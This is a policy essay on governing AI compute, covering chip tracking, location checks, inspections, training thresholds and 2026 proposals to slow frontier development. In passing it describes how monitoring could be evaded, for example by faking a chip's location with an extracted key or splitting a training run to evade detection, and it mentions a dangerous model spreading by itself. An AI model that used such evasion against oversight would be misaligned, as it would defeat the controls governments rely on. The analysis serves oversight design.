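Production is the easiest stage to watch. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that fewer than two dozen factories made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Inspectors could compare the wafers that enter a factory with the working chips that leave it to establish how many chips exist. This comparison would also expose the size of each customer's orders and the factory's yield (the share of chips that work), which manufacturers guard closely.

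A registry would give every chip a number and record each sale until the chip is destroyed. It would show only who should have each chip, so inspectors would still have to compare its records with what they find. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and considers a registry ordinary engineering. The number must be hard to copy onto another chip, and Nvidia's H100 already contains secret keys fixed during manufacture. Whoever keeps the registry would know how much computing power every company and army owns. Sastry and colleagues warn that an oppressive government could misuse the registry.

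### Locating a chip by timing its replies

A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a valid answer from a chip 5 milliseconds after querying it, the chip is at most 500 km away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Someone cheating could delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but could not make the answer arrive sooner. A slow answer proves little, because busy networks also cause delays.

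Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, says working prototypes already exist on H100s. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Johor from Singapore. The method exposes few secrets because the operator reveals only a rough area, but it can't detect a Chinese company that rents the chip remotely.

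The chip's secret key is the weak point in location verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, warn that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. A computer in Singapore could then respond to location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already sells chips with part of this technology. Its free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a program that reads each server's temperature, power use and errors and sends them to Nvidia. Once a day or on request, the chip also signs a description of its firmware. Nvidia compares this description with the expected values to confirm that the chip is genuine and unaltered. Nvidia supports this check only on its Blackwell and Vera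 Rubin chips, not on the H100 or H200.

A valid signature does not show where a chip is. The release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* mention a location field without explaining how the software fills it in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server data and signal delays, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says Nvidia has not specified its method.

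When Nvidia first announced its Fleet Intelligence service, it called the service optional and stressed that its chips had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". On 30 November 2026 it said that "neoclouds" outside the United States, specialist companies that rent out AI chips, would have to use it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites. If they were all B300s, 100,000 chips would make up about 0.6% of the world's expected computing capacity at the end of 2026. Nvidia has given no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has announced no penalty for refusing.

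A smuggler would not install the program. A chip that stops reporting might be in China, but it might also be broken or in a storeroom, so Nvidia would still need sales records and inspectors to find out.

Congress may soon require some form of chip verification. Eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). One of its sponsors, Bill Foster, had earlier told Reuters that he also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42–0 in March 2026 was milder, requiring neither tracking technology nor a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

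The House committee on China nevertheless presented the Chip Security Act as a location-verification law, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Both descriptions have some basis, because the Commerce Department would choose the method. The committee's text also allows "periodic on-site audits", as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that inspectors should arrive unannounced, since an operator who knows the date can move the evidence.

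The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes the association's objection hard to defend for the newest chips.

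People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg's Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval supporters needed on 3 December to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet voted on the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The bill's March text gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. If the world's computing capacity grows 2.7-fold in that year, 63% of the capacity at the end of it will be new, and exporters will have been free to ship their share without any security mechanism.

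Informants could fill some of the gaps. The Senate has passed a separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and staff interviews to be effective for checking almost any claim about AI development.

### Inspecting a data centre

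Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, compare them with the registry and leave cameras to make sure that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed it. It would prove that the declared chips are present, but it would also show foreigners the building, its equipment and its security. Ansari also considers inspection usable now, but says it needs a lot of staff and cannot be continuous.

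Undeclared sites are harder to find. Satellites can detect the heat of a large data centre, and electricity companies already measure its power use. Training the language model BLOOM drew about 150 kilowatts on average, and a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 160 times as much. But power use alone does not distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often a test based on power use would raise a false alarm. A government could also divide its chips among many ordinary-looking buildings. For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres.

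### Finding out what the chips compute

Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and how much data moves between them. Software trained on such measurements has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. However, those customers were not trying to hide what they were doing, and no one has systematically tested the method against people who are.

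Even 5% is a large gap, since an error of 1% at a large data centre can hide a training run above the European threshold. A customer could also divide the work between several providers. A model by RAND researchers shows that someone could disguise a training run the size of BLOOM's (5.8 × 10^23 FLOP) as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each.

Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter method called compute accounting. The operator declares every job and proves that enough of the declarations are true to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The operator of a data centre with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would have to account for more than 99% of the year's chip-hours to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP.

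Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model's parameters during training, and the inspectors rerun the training from one copy to see whether they arrive at the next. This exposes far more than any earlier stage of verification, because it requires the code, the training data and the parameters. Rival states would need a computer that both trust to keep this material secret, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

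An alternative is to make training impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange gradients, the corrections to its parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B, one full set takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. If these chips write 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, they need to send out only 0.4 megabytes a second. A limit of one megabyte a second would let them serve customers normally, but sending one set of Llama's gradients would take more than nine days.

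Developers can compress gradients and exchange them less often. The distributed project INTELLECT-1 exchanged them only once every 38 minutes. But even with hundredfold compression, each exchange in the example would take over two hours. The 128 chips could still train a model by themselves. If they were H100s, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, half of what DeepSeek used to train V3.

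### Which mechanisms need new chips

Ansari's ratings separate methods that governments could use now from those that exist mainly on paper:

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records; recognising training when operators cooperate; measuring power use; physical inspection |
| Needs engineering but no new science | Chip registries; location by signal delay; limits on the size of clusters |
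| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip; proof of how a developer trained a model; secure off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips with built-in limits on links to other chips; training runs that several governments must unlock together |

Most of the methods a treaty between rivals would depend on are in the lower half of the table. The main exception is physical inspection.

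Engineers have proposed three ways to count operations on a chip. One spreads about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each of which disables part of it when its permitted amount of computation runs out. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari suspects that real protection against tampering would take more transistors. Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed case with the AI chip, where it records the chip's work and erases its own secret keys if someone breaks in. The third and cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters that chips already have, but those are meant for finding faults, and an owner can interfere with them.

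The estimate that Ansari uses allows 18 months to 4 years to develop such features, and another 4 years for enough chips to have them. The second part looks pessimistic at current growth. Suppose every new chip has the feature from some date onward and nobody retires old ones. If the installed stock grows by a factor *g* each year, old chips make up 1/*g*^*t* of it after *t* years, and the feature covers half of the stock after:

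*t* = ln 2 / ln *g*

| Annual growth of the installed stock | Half covered after | 90% covered after |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| 2.7× (expected for 2026) | 8.4 months | 2.3 years |
| 2× | 12 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.5× | 21 months | 5.7 years |

If the stock of chips grows 2.7-fold a year, chips without the feature would make up only about 2% of it after four years. Fast growth therefore helps a government supervise the largest clusters, which mostly use new chips.

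The falling share of old chips is much less help to a government worried about old chips in secret places, because their number does not fall with it. If developing the feature took 18 months from the end of 2026, the stock would grow in that time from about 54 million to 240 million H100-equivalents, all without the feature. A stock of 240 million is enough for more than 7,000 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP, each lasting 90 days. Scher and Thiergart hope to avoid this problem with a version of the guarantee processor that engineers could add to existing chips. They think designing and testing it would take less than two years, but Ansari, writing 17 months later, reports that nobody had built one.

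### Proposals to cap training

Some researchers want these tools for an international agreement that would stop AI development beyond a certain point. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button". Chips would stop after a fixed number of operations, or would need regular permission to keep running. A worldwide registry would track them, and governments could limit how many chips factories produce.

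The paper mentions 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster as typical figures from regulatory proposals, without adopting either as its own cap. The two would work badly together as prohibitions, because a cluster at the speed limit could reach the training limit in three days. The cluster limit would have to be about 800 H100s to keep a cluster from reaching that total within a year. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would also forbid new models on the scale of the roughly 30 that developers had trained by April 2025.

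Scher and Thiergart do not settle on a number either, but they warn that several sites of 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. Seven such sites with H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres, because a state trying to cheat would avoid the large ones.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, outlines a stricter version. States would ban training above a threshold, move all clusters over a certain size into monitored data centres and send new chips only there. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient or easier to distribute. People could keep using existing models. Barnett does not specify the threshold or the cluster size, which almost entirely determine the number of sites to inspect.

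### Could governments lose the option?

Barnett's main question is what would make such restraint impossible. The paper lists 15 developments and rates how easily governments could reverse each of them. It does not grade the evidence, so the last column of this table is a separate judgement:

| Development | Can governments reverse it? | Evidence that it is happening |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can track existing chips | With difficulty | Moderate: smuggling is common, but most capacity is in large sites |
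| Nobody can track new chips | With difficulty | Weak: a few factories still make nearly all of them |
| Operators defeat the monitoring | Yes | None yet, because no such system exists |
| Training works across many small sites | With difficulty | Moderate: proven for models of up to 10 billion parameters |
| Better algorithms reduce the compute needed | Almost impossible | Strong, though estimates of the speed vary widely |
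| New methods or more inference replace training | Almost impossible | Good for inference, speculative for new methods |
| Limits on AI research fail | With difficulty | None yet, because no such limits exist |
| A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Disputed, with no agreed test |
| Someone publishes or steals such a model | Almost impossible | Indirect: copying a model is easy |
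| Such a model spreads by itself | Almost impossible | Speculative |
| Society comes to depend on AI | With difficulty | Moderate: companies are investing on that assumption |
| AI companies block restrictions | Yes | Strong for lobbying, mixed for success |
| States refuse inspections | Yes | Moderate: no major power has accepted them for AI |
| States do not punish violations | Yes | Little, because no agreement exists |
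| Power spreads to more countries, or the US and China fight | With difficulty | Weak for both as obstacles so far |

China's smuggled chips may amount to 560,000 H100-equivalents. That is only about 1% of the world total expected for the end of 2026, but it would be enough for 17 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP if their owners could combine them. The chips are scattered for now, so the danger depends on how well distributed training works. A ten-billion-parameter model trained this way is far smaller than DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and Ansari quotes researchers who are unsure whether the technique can keep up with leading models.

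Barnett considers the training of a catastrophically dangerous model more important than anything that happens to chips. Such models include those that could do much of the research needed to build a dangerous successor. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and developers make many copies during training. A government that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival, so inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could run the model.

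Barnett argues that governments should act early because no one can identify the points of no return in advance. That is a good reason for cheap steps such as chip registries and location checks, which also help to enforce export controls. The case for expensive measures is weaker, because a government that doesn't know when the point will come can't tell how much time they would gain. Ansari estimates that distributed training and new chip factories will end the opportunity for hardware controls around 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and around 2036 in an optimistic one. Features that took five and a half to eight years from 2026 would arrive between late 2031 and 2034.

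### Privacy, power and distrust

Monitoring computing jobs can reveal a company's research plans or a customer's private data. Secure areas inside a chip could let an inspector confirm one fact about a job without seeing the rest. But according to Ansari, the H100's secure area protects jobs on one chip at a time, whereas leading models are trained on thousands of chips.

Remote off-switches raise a more serious objection, because the US government could shut down another country's data centres during a trade dispute if American chips needed regular permission to run. Some designs would require approval from a majority of several governments, but nobody has built one or decided what happens when a government does not respond. An early draft of the Chip Security Act avoided off-switches, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Barnett's advice to sell fewer chips directly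 to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead would make tracking easier but give a few cloud companies even more control.

States can also attack their own chips. A specialised laboratory can open one and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands would take too long. Ansari worries more about someone adding a hidden weakness at the factory, which would affect a whole production run. The paper argues that chips don't have to resist every attack as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, as a broken seal does in a nuclear plant.

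Inspectors would still need access to data centres, and neither the United States nor China is likely to welcome them into military ones. Barnett, like Baker, cites the missile inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted, but unlike missiles, chips also have civilian uses, such as running banks and hospitals. If states could not agree on how to monitor working chips, Barnett's last resort is to switch them off and let foreign inspectors confirm that they have no power. This would need almost no new technology, but it would also stop those chips from running existing AI models.

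## Rules designed to be revised, and the alternative of slowing development

Legal scholars call the difficulty of regulating fast-changing technology the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as when "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation." In his chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures are often deadlocked, agencies struggle to change their rules and courts are slow. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others under no effective rules. Both have happened with compute. In late 1999 American supercomputer controls applied to some machines with a single ordinary processor, and until November 2026 Chinese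 companies could rent large numbers of advanced chips abroad.

Regulating earlier has its own drawbacks. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to change while it is new, when nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. *The Pacing Problem Unplugged, Part 1*, from the American Academy of Actuaries, also warns that early rules may be badly framed or may cover an innovation that soon disappears. European Union negotiators faced this problem when they agreed on a training-compute threshold in December 2023. Nine months later, OpenAI's first reasoning model showed how much a model could gain by computing for longer when it answers.

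A government can respond by making its rules easier to change or by slowing the technology down.

### How long rules take

| Rule | From proposal to force | Between revisions |
|---|---|---|
| US supercomputer limits, 1996–2002 | 6 months for notification levels, later cut to 2 | 4 to 42 months |
| US chip export controls, since 2022 | A few days to 4 months | 1 to 14 months, but the TPP limit of 4,800 has not changed |
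| EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP | 20 months from agreement to the first duties, 32 to fines | No revision in 36 months |
| California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP | 23 months, counting from the bill vetoed in 2024 | No revision in 11 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | 19 months from passage | Not yet in force |
| Chip Security Act | Not passed after 19 months | – |
| Stronger nuclear inspections after the 1991 Gulf War | 6 years to agree on the Additional Protocol | – |

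A threshold with a tenfold margin lasts about 17 months if it is meant to single out leading models. If it is meant to catch a fixed capability, and algorithms improve sixfold a year, it lasts about 15 months. All the legislatures in the table took longer than that. Nuclear inspectors could take six years because the amount of plutonium in a bomb hardly changed, but the training compute of leading models would grow almost 16,000-fold in that time at the current rate.

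Only the export control officials worked fast enough, though political disagreement could still delay them, as it did over remote access. They could also drop a rule quickly, as they did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

Officials would have to revise a threshold for leading models every five months to keep it within a factor of two of its target. If they revised it yearly, it would be off by a factor of five at the end of each year. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

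### Letting officials change the number

If the European Commission changes the AI Act's threshold by a delegated act, the European Parliament or the member states' ministers have three months to block the change, or six if they ask for more time. Even six months would be fast enough to keep pace with hardware growth. But the Commission decides when the threshold needs to change, and so far it has not changed it.

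A fixed review date does not guarantee timely revision. American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its national air-quality standards every five years, yet the 1978 lead standard did not change until 2008, and the review happened only after an environmental group sued. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year, but the legislature still has to pass them.

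An expiry date puts more pressure on lawmakers, because the rule ends if they do nothing. American drug law lets the attorney general put a new drug under the strictest controls after 30 days' notice, without the usual scientific review, but the order expires after two years, or three if extended. In February 2018 officials used this power on a whole class of drugs related to fentanyl, because chemists kept altering the molecule to avoid bans on particular versions, much as Nvidia redesigned its chips for China. Congress repeatedly extended the controls before making them permanent in July 2025.

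Lawmakers could set a compute threshold to expire after 18 months, which is roughly its useful life. But if they were deadlocked when the date arrived, companies would have no duties. An expiry date therefore favours those who want no rule, including well-funded companies in the United States.

### Letting the number change by itself

With automatic indexing, legislators choose a formula and officials only do the arithmetic. The International Energy Agency's oil rule works this way, since 90 days of net imports is a different amount of oil each year. So does American merger law, which requires companies to report large acquisitions in advance. The reporting threshold, originally $50 million, has followed the size of the economy since 2005 and reached $126.4 million in 2025.

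A formula that assumes a growth rate can be wrong. Suppose a law sets a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run and raises it fivefold every year, but the largest run grows only 3.2-fold a year. After three years, the threshold will be 38% of the largest run and will miss many of the models it was meant to cover.

A threshold defined as a share of the largest training run doesn't need a forecast. Air-quality law limits toxic pollutants in a similar way. The limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average of the cleanest 12% in the same industry, so as some plants get cleaner, the next revision has to be stricter for the rest.

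The table below compares a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP with one set at a tenth of the largest run. It assumes that the largest run starts at 10^27 FLOP and that each year it grows fivefold, algorithms improve sixfold and chip performance per dollar rises by 49%. The threshold that covers the model is given in brackets.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10^27 (both) | 5 × 10^27 (both) | 2.5 × 10^28 (both) | 1.3 × 10^29 (both) |
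| Indexed threshold | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| Rival that uses a twentieth of the leader's compute | 5 × 10^25 (neither) | 2.5 × 10^26 (fixed) | 1.3 × 10^27 (fixed) | 6.3 × 10^27 (fixed) |
| Laboratory with a constant budget | 5 × 10^25 (neither) | 7.5 × 10^25 (neither) | 1.1 × 10^26 (fixed) | 1.7 × 10^26 (fixed) |
| Model that only matches the first leader | 10^27 (both) | 1.7 × 10^26 (fixed) | 2.8 × 10^25 (neither) | 4.6 × 10^24 (neither) |

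The indexed threshold never covers the laboratory with a constant budget, while the fixed one does from the second year, although the laboratory has fallen far behind. But the indexed threshold also loses track of the original capability sooner. The compute needed for that capability falls sixfold a year while the threshold rises fivefold, so they meet when 30^*t* = 10:

*t* = ln 10 / ln 30 ≈ 0.68 years

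That is about eight months, compared with 15 months for the fixed threshold. A government worried about a particular capability would need a second, lower threshold, perhaps with lighter duties.

Indexing the threshold to the largest model keeps the regulator's workload steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at about a third of the largest model's compute (half an order of magnitude below it) would cover around seven new models a year, and that one at about a thirtieth (one and a half orders of magnitude below) would cover 21 or 22. Their method gave wide ranges, which included the true count for every year from 2020 to 2023. A government could therefore choose its threshold according to the number of inspectors it has.

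However, regulators would need to know the size of the largest training run, and developers have become secretive. A single enormous run could also raise the threshold so far that the rules no longer covered any other company. Regulators could reduce both problems by calculating the threshold once a year from confidential reports and using the average of the five largest runs.

### Perplexity as a capability threshold

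In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that would account for better algorithms. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. If a new algorithm lets a developer reach the same perplexity with a sixth of the compute, a perplexity threshold still covers the model.

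OpenAI published its own perplexity figures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed them in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but pointed out two weaknesses. Perplexity measures only pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text, and it depends on how a developer divides text into tokens and on which text it tests. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph because most of the progress between them came from reasoning and other training after pretraining, so a perplexity threshold would have treated them almost alike. An employee of the evaluation group METR, writing in a personal capacity, still thought perplexity was a much better measure than compute alone. That seems right for algorithmic improvements in pretraining, but regulators would need direct tests for everything that happens afterwards.

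### Watching companies instead of models

SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose their fuller duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million. Legislators choose this threshold, and accounts show whether a company exceeds it. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the cost of compliance. A test based on research spending would also cover a well-funded start-up with no sales, though companies have some freedom to decide what counts as research.

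If the aim is to single out the leading models, a spending test would stay useful for longer than a compute threshold. Training costs for those models grow 3.5-fold a year, so a tenfold margin would last 22 months, compared with 17 for a compute threshold. But the cost of repeating an old capability falls almost ninefold a year, because both algorithms and chips improve. A spending test aimed at that capability would therefore last only about 13 months, two or three fewer than a compute threshold.

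Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies avoids the need for a numerical limit on models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators "employee-like access", and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to provide it, modeled on bank supervision. Evaluators who are there all year can notice a new training method long before legislators hear of it.

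For now, the companies decide how much the evaluators see. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. Diario TI reports that METR found Anthropic's progress had almost doubled in speed over the past year, mainly because the company used its own AI, but that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

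Bank supervision also shows that access is not enough. The Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against Silicon Valley Bank when it failed in March 2023. They had seen many of the problems but did not force the bank to fix them in time. An evaluator who can only write reports would have even less power to get problems fixed.

### What a delay is worth

Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments periodically revisit which hardware they control, but expect controls only to delay the spread of a capability. On this view, a threshold only has to work until people have prepared for the capability, so its value depends on what they do in the meantime.

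Some defences can be prepared in the time available. A software company that learns of a flaw on the first day can usually write a fix well before open-weight models catch up with the leading closed ones, although many hospitals and factories will be slow to install it.

Other defences take longer. The first approval of a Covid-19 vaccine came almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that was exceptionally fast. Security features for AI chips would take at least 18 months. Tighter export controls might gain a few months, which would not be enough for either.

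The delay may also go to waste. A company that is ahead may use the time to develop new products, and a government may not know that the dangerous capability exists. Some dangers may have no good defence. Even then, a delay temporarily limits how many people have the capability, which helps but doesn't solve the problem.

### The 2026 proposals to slow development

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", because companies are close to automating AI research and none of them can risk slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows how much the signatories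 disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning ahead to acting in a panic.

Amodei, who had also signed, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. He wanted embedded evaluators first, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with rivals such as China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

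On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls and an outside auditor for each company, but the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court.

Amodei made the proposals more specific on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out five principles for a law, including a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could use it for safety work but not to develop the next one. According to Diario TI, he also prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. An agency could block a model above a threshold unless safety had improved enough, but he gives no figures for the thresholds.

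Anthropic adopted a shorter, 14-day version of the waiting period for itself, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it over time. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Hours later, OpenAI's leaders published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards, with perplexity as one of the measures. OpenAI's leaders mention shared standards but, as Diario TI points out, no specific role for government.

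The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that the government act only if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold. The government would then encourage companies to move chips and staff to other work, such as running existing models for more customers. Of these ideas, this is the closest to the wartime allocation of steel, but the government would have to verify how companies were using their chips.

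### Could the law catch up?

Slower development would make every threshold last longer. The EU's first power to fine comes 32 months after its agreement. For a tenfold margin to last that long, the training compute of leading models would have to grow no more than 2.4-fold a year, instead of fivefold.

Amodei's waiting period targets research rather than compute, so it would mostly affect algorithms. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every six months, and each model's improvements depend entirely on help from the previous one. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle to eight or nine months, and a threshold aimed at a fixed capability would last 21 to 23 months instead of 15. That is about as long as California and New York needed for their laws. Anthropic's 14-day wait would extend the threshold's life by only about five weeks. Both estimates overstate the delay, since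 researchers and older models would keep working during the wait.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumes, optimistically, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level, so six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks. The proposed legal wait would add 12 to 18 months. That reaches the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, said could greatly reduce the danger.

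A law to slow AI would have to go through the same slow legislatures. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with domestic regulation rather than an international agreement. A commenter on the group's blog objected that no existing American statute mentions compute allocation, large training runs or limits on capability, so an agency could not simply order a slowdown. The dispute over whether BIS may regulate rented chips suggests that courts would take this objection seriously.

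Amodei accepts that laws take time and wants companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back, and cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under competitive pressure from Airbus. OpenAI says its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

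### Too slow for Trump, too fast for others

In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins" (quoted by Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times was also hostile, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly.

Some arithmetic supports Trump's worry. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is at times six to 12 months. If each wait delayed American progress by two or three months and Chinese companies did not wait, the lead would disappear after two to six generations of models. Amodei proposes tightening export controls at the same time. Ending both remote access and smuggling might set China back by about four and a half months, enough to make up for one or two waits.

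Another objection is that the plan would concentrate power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, quotes the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not the officials who could stop it. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules in their own favour. Amodei would exempt smaller developers, but that answers only part of the objection. An agency that could block any leading model would need limits of its own, such as a duty to publish its reasons and a right of appeal against its decisions.

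Others think slowing down is far too little. Häggström compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing is to stop the car. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban would not need a new number every year, but someone would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligent, and governments would have to enforce it on every developer with enough chips. *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* argues that governments have significant leverage to do this because AI development depends on so much compute from one narrow supply chain.
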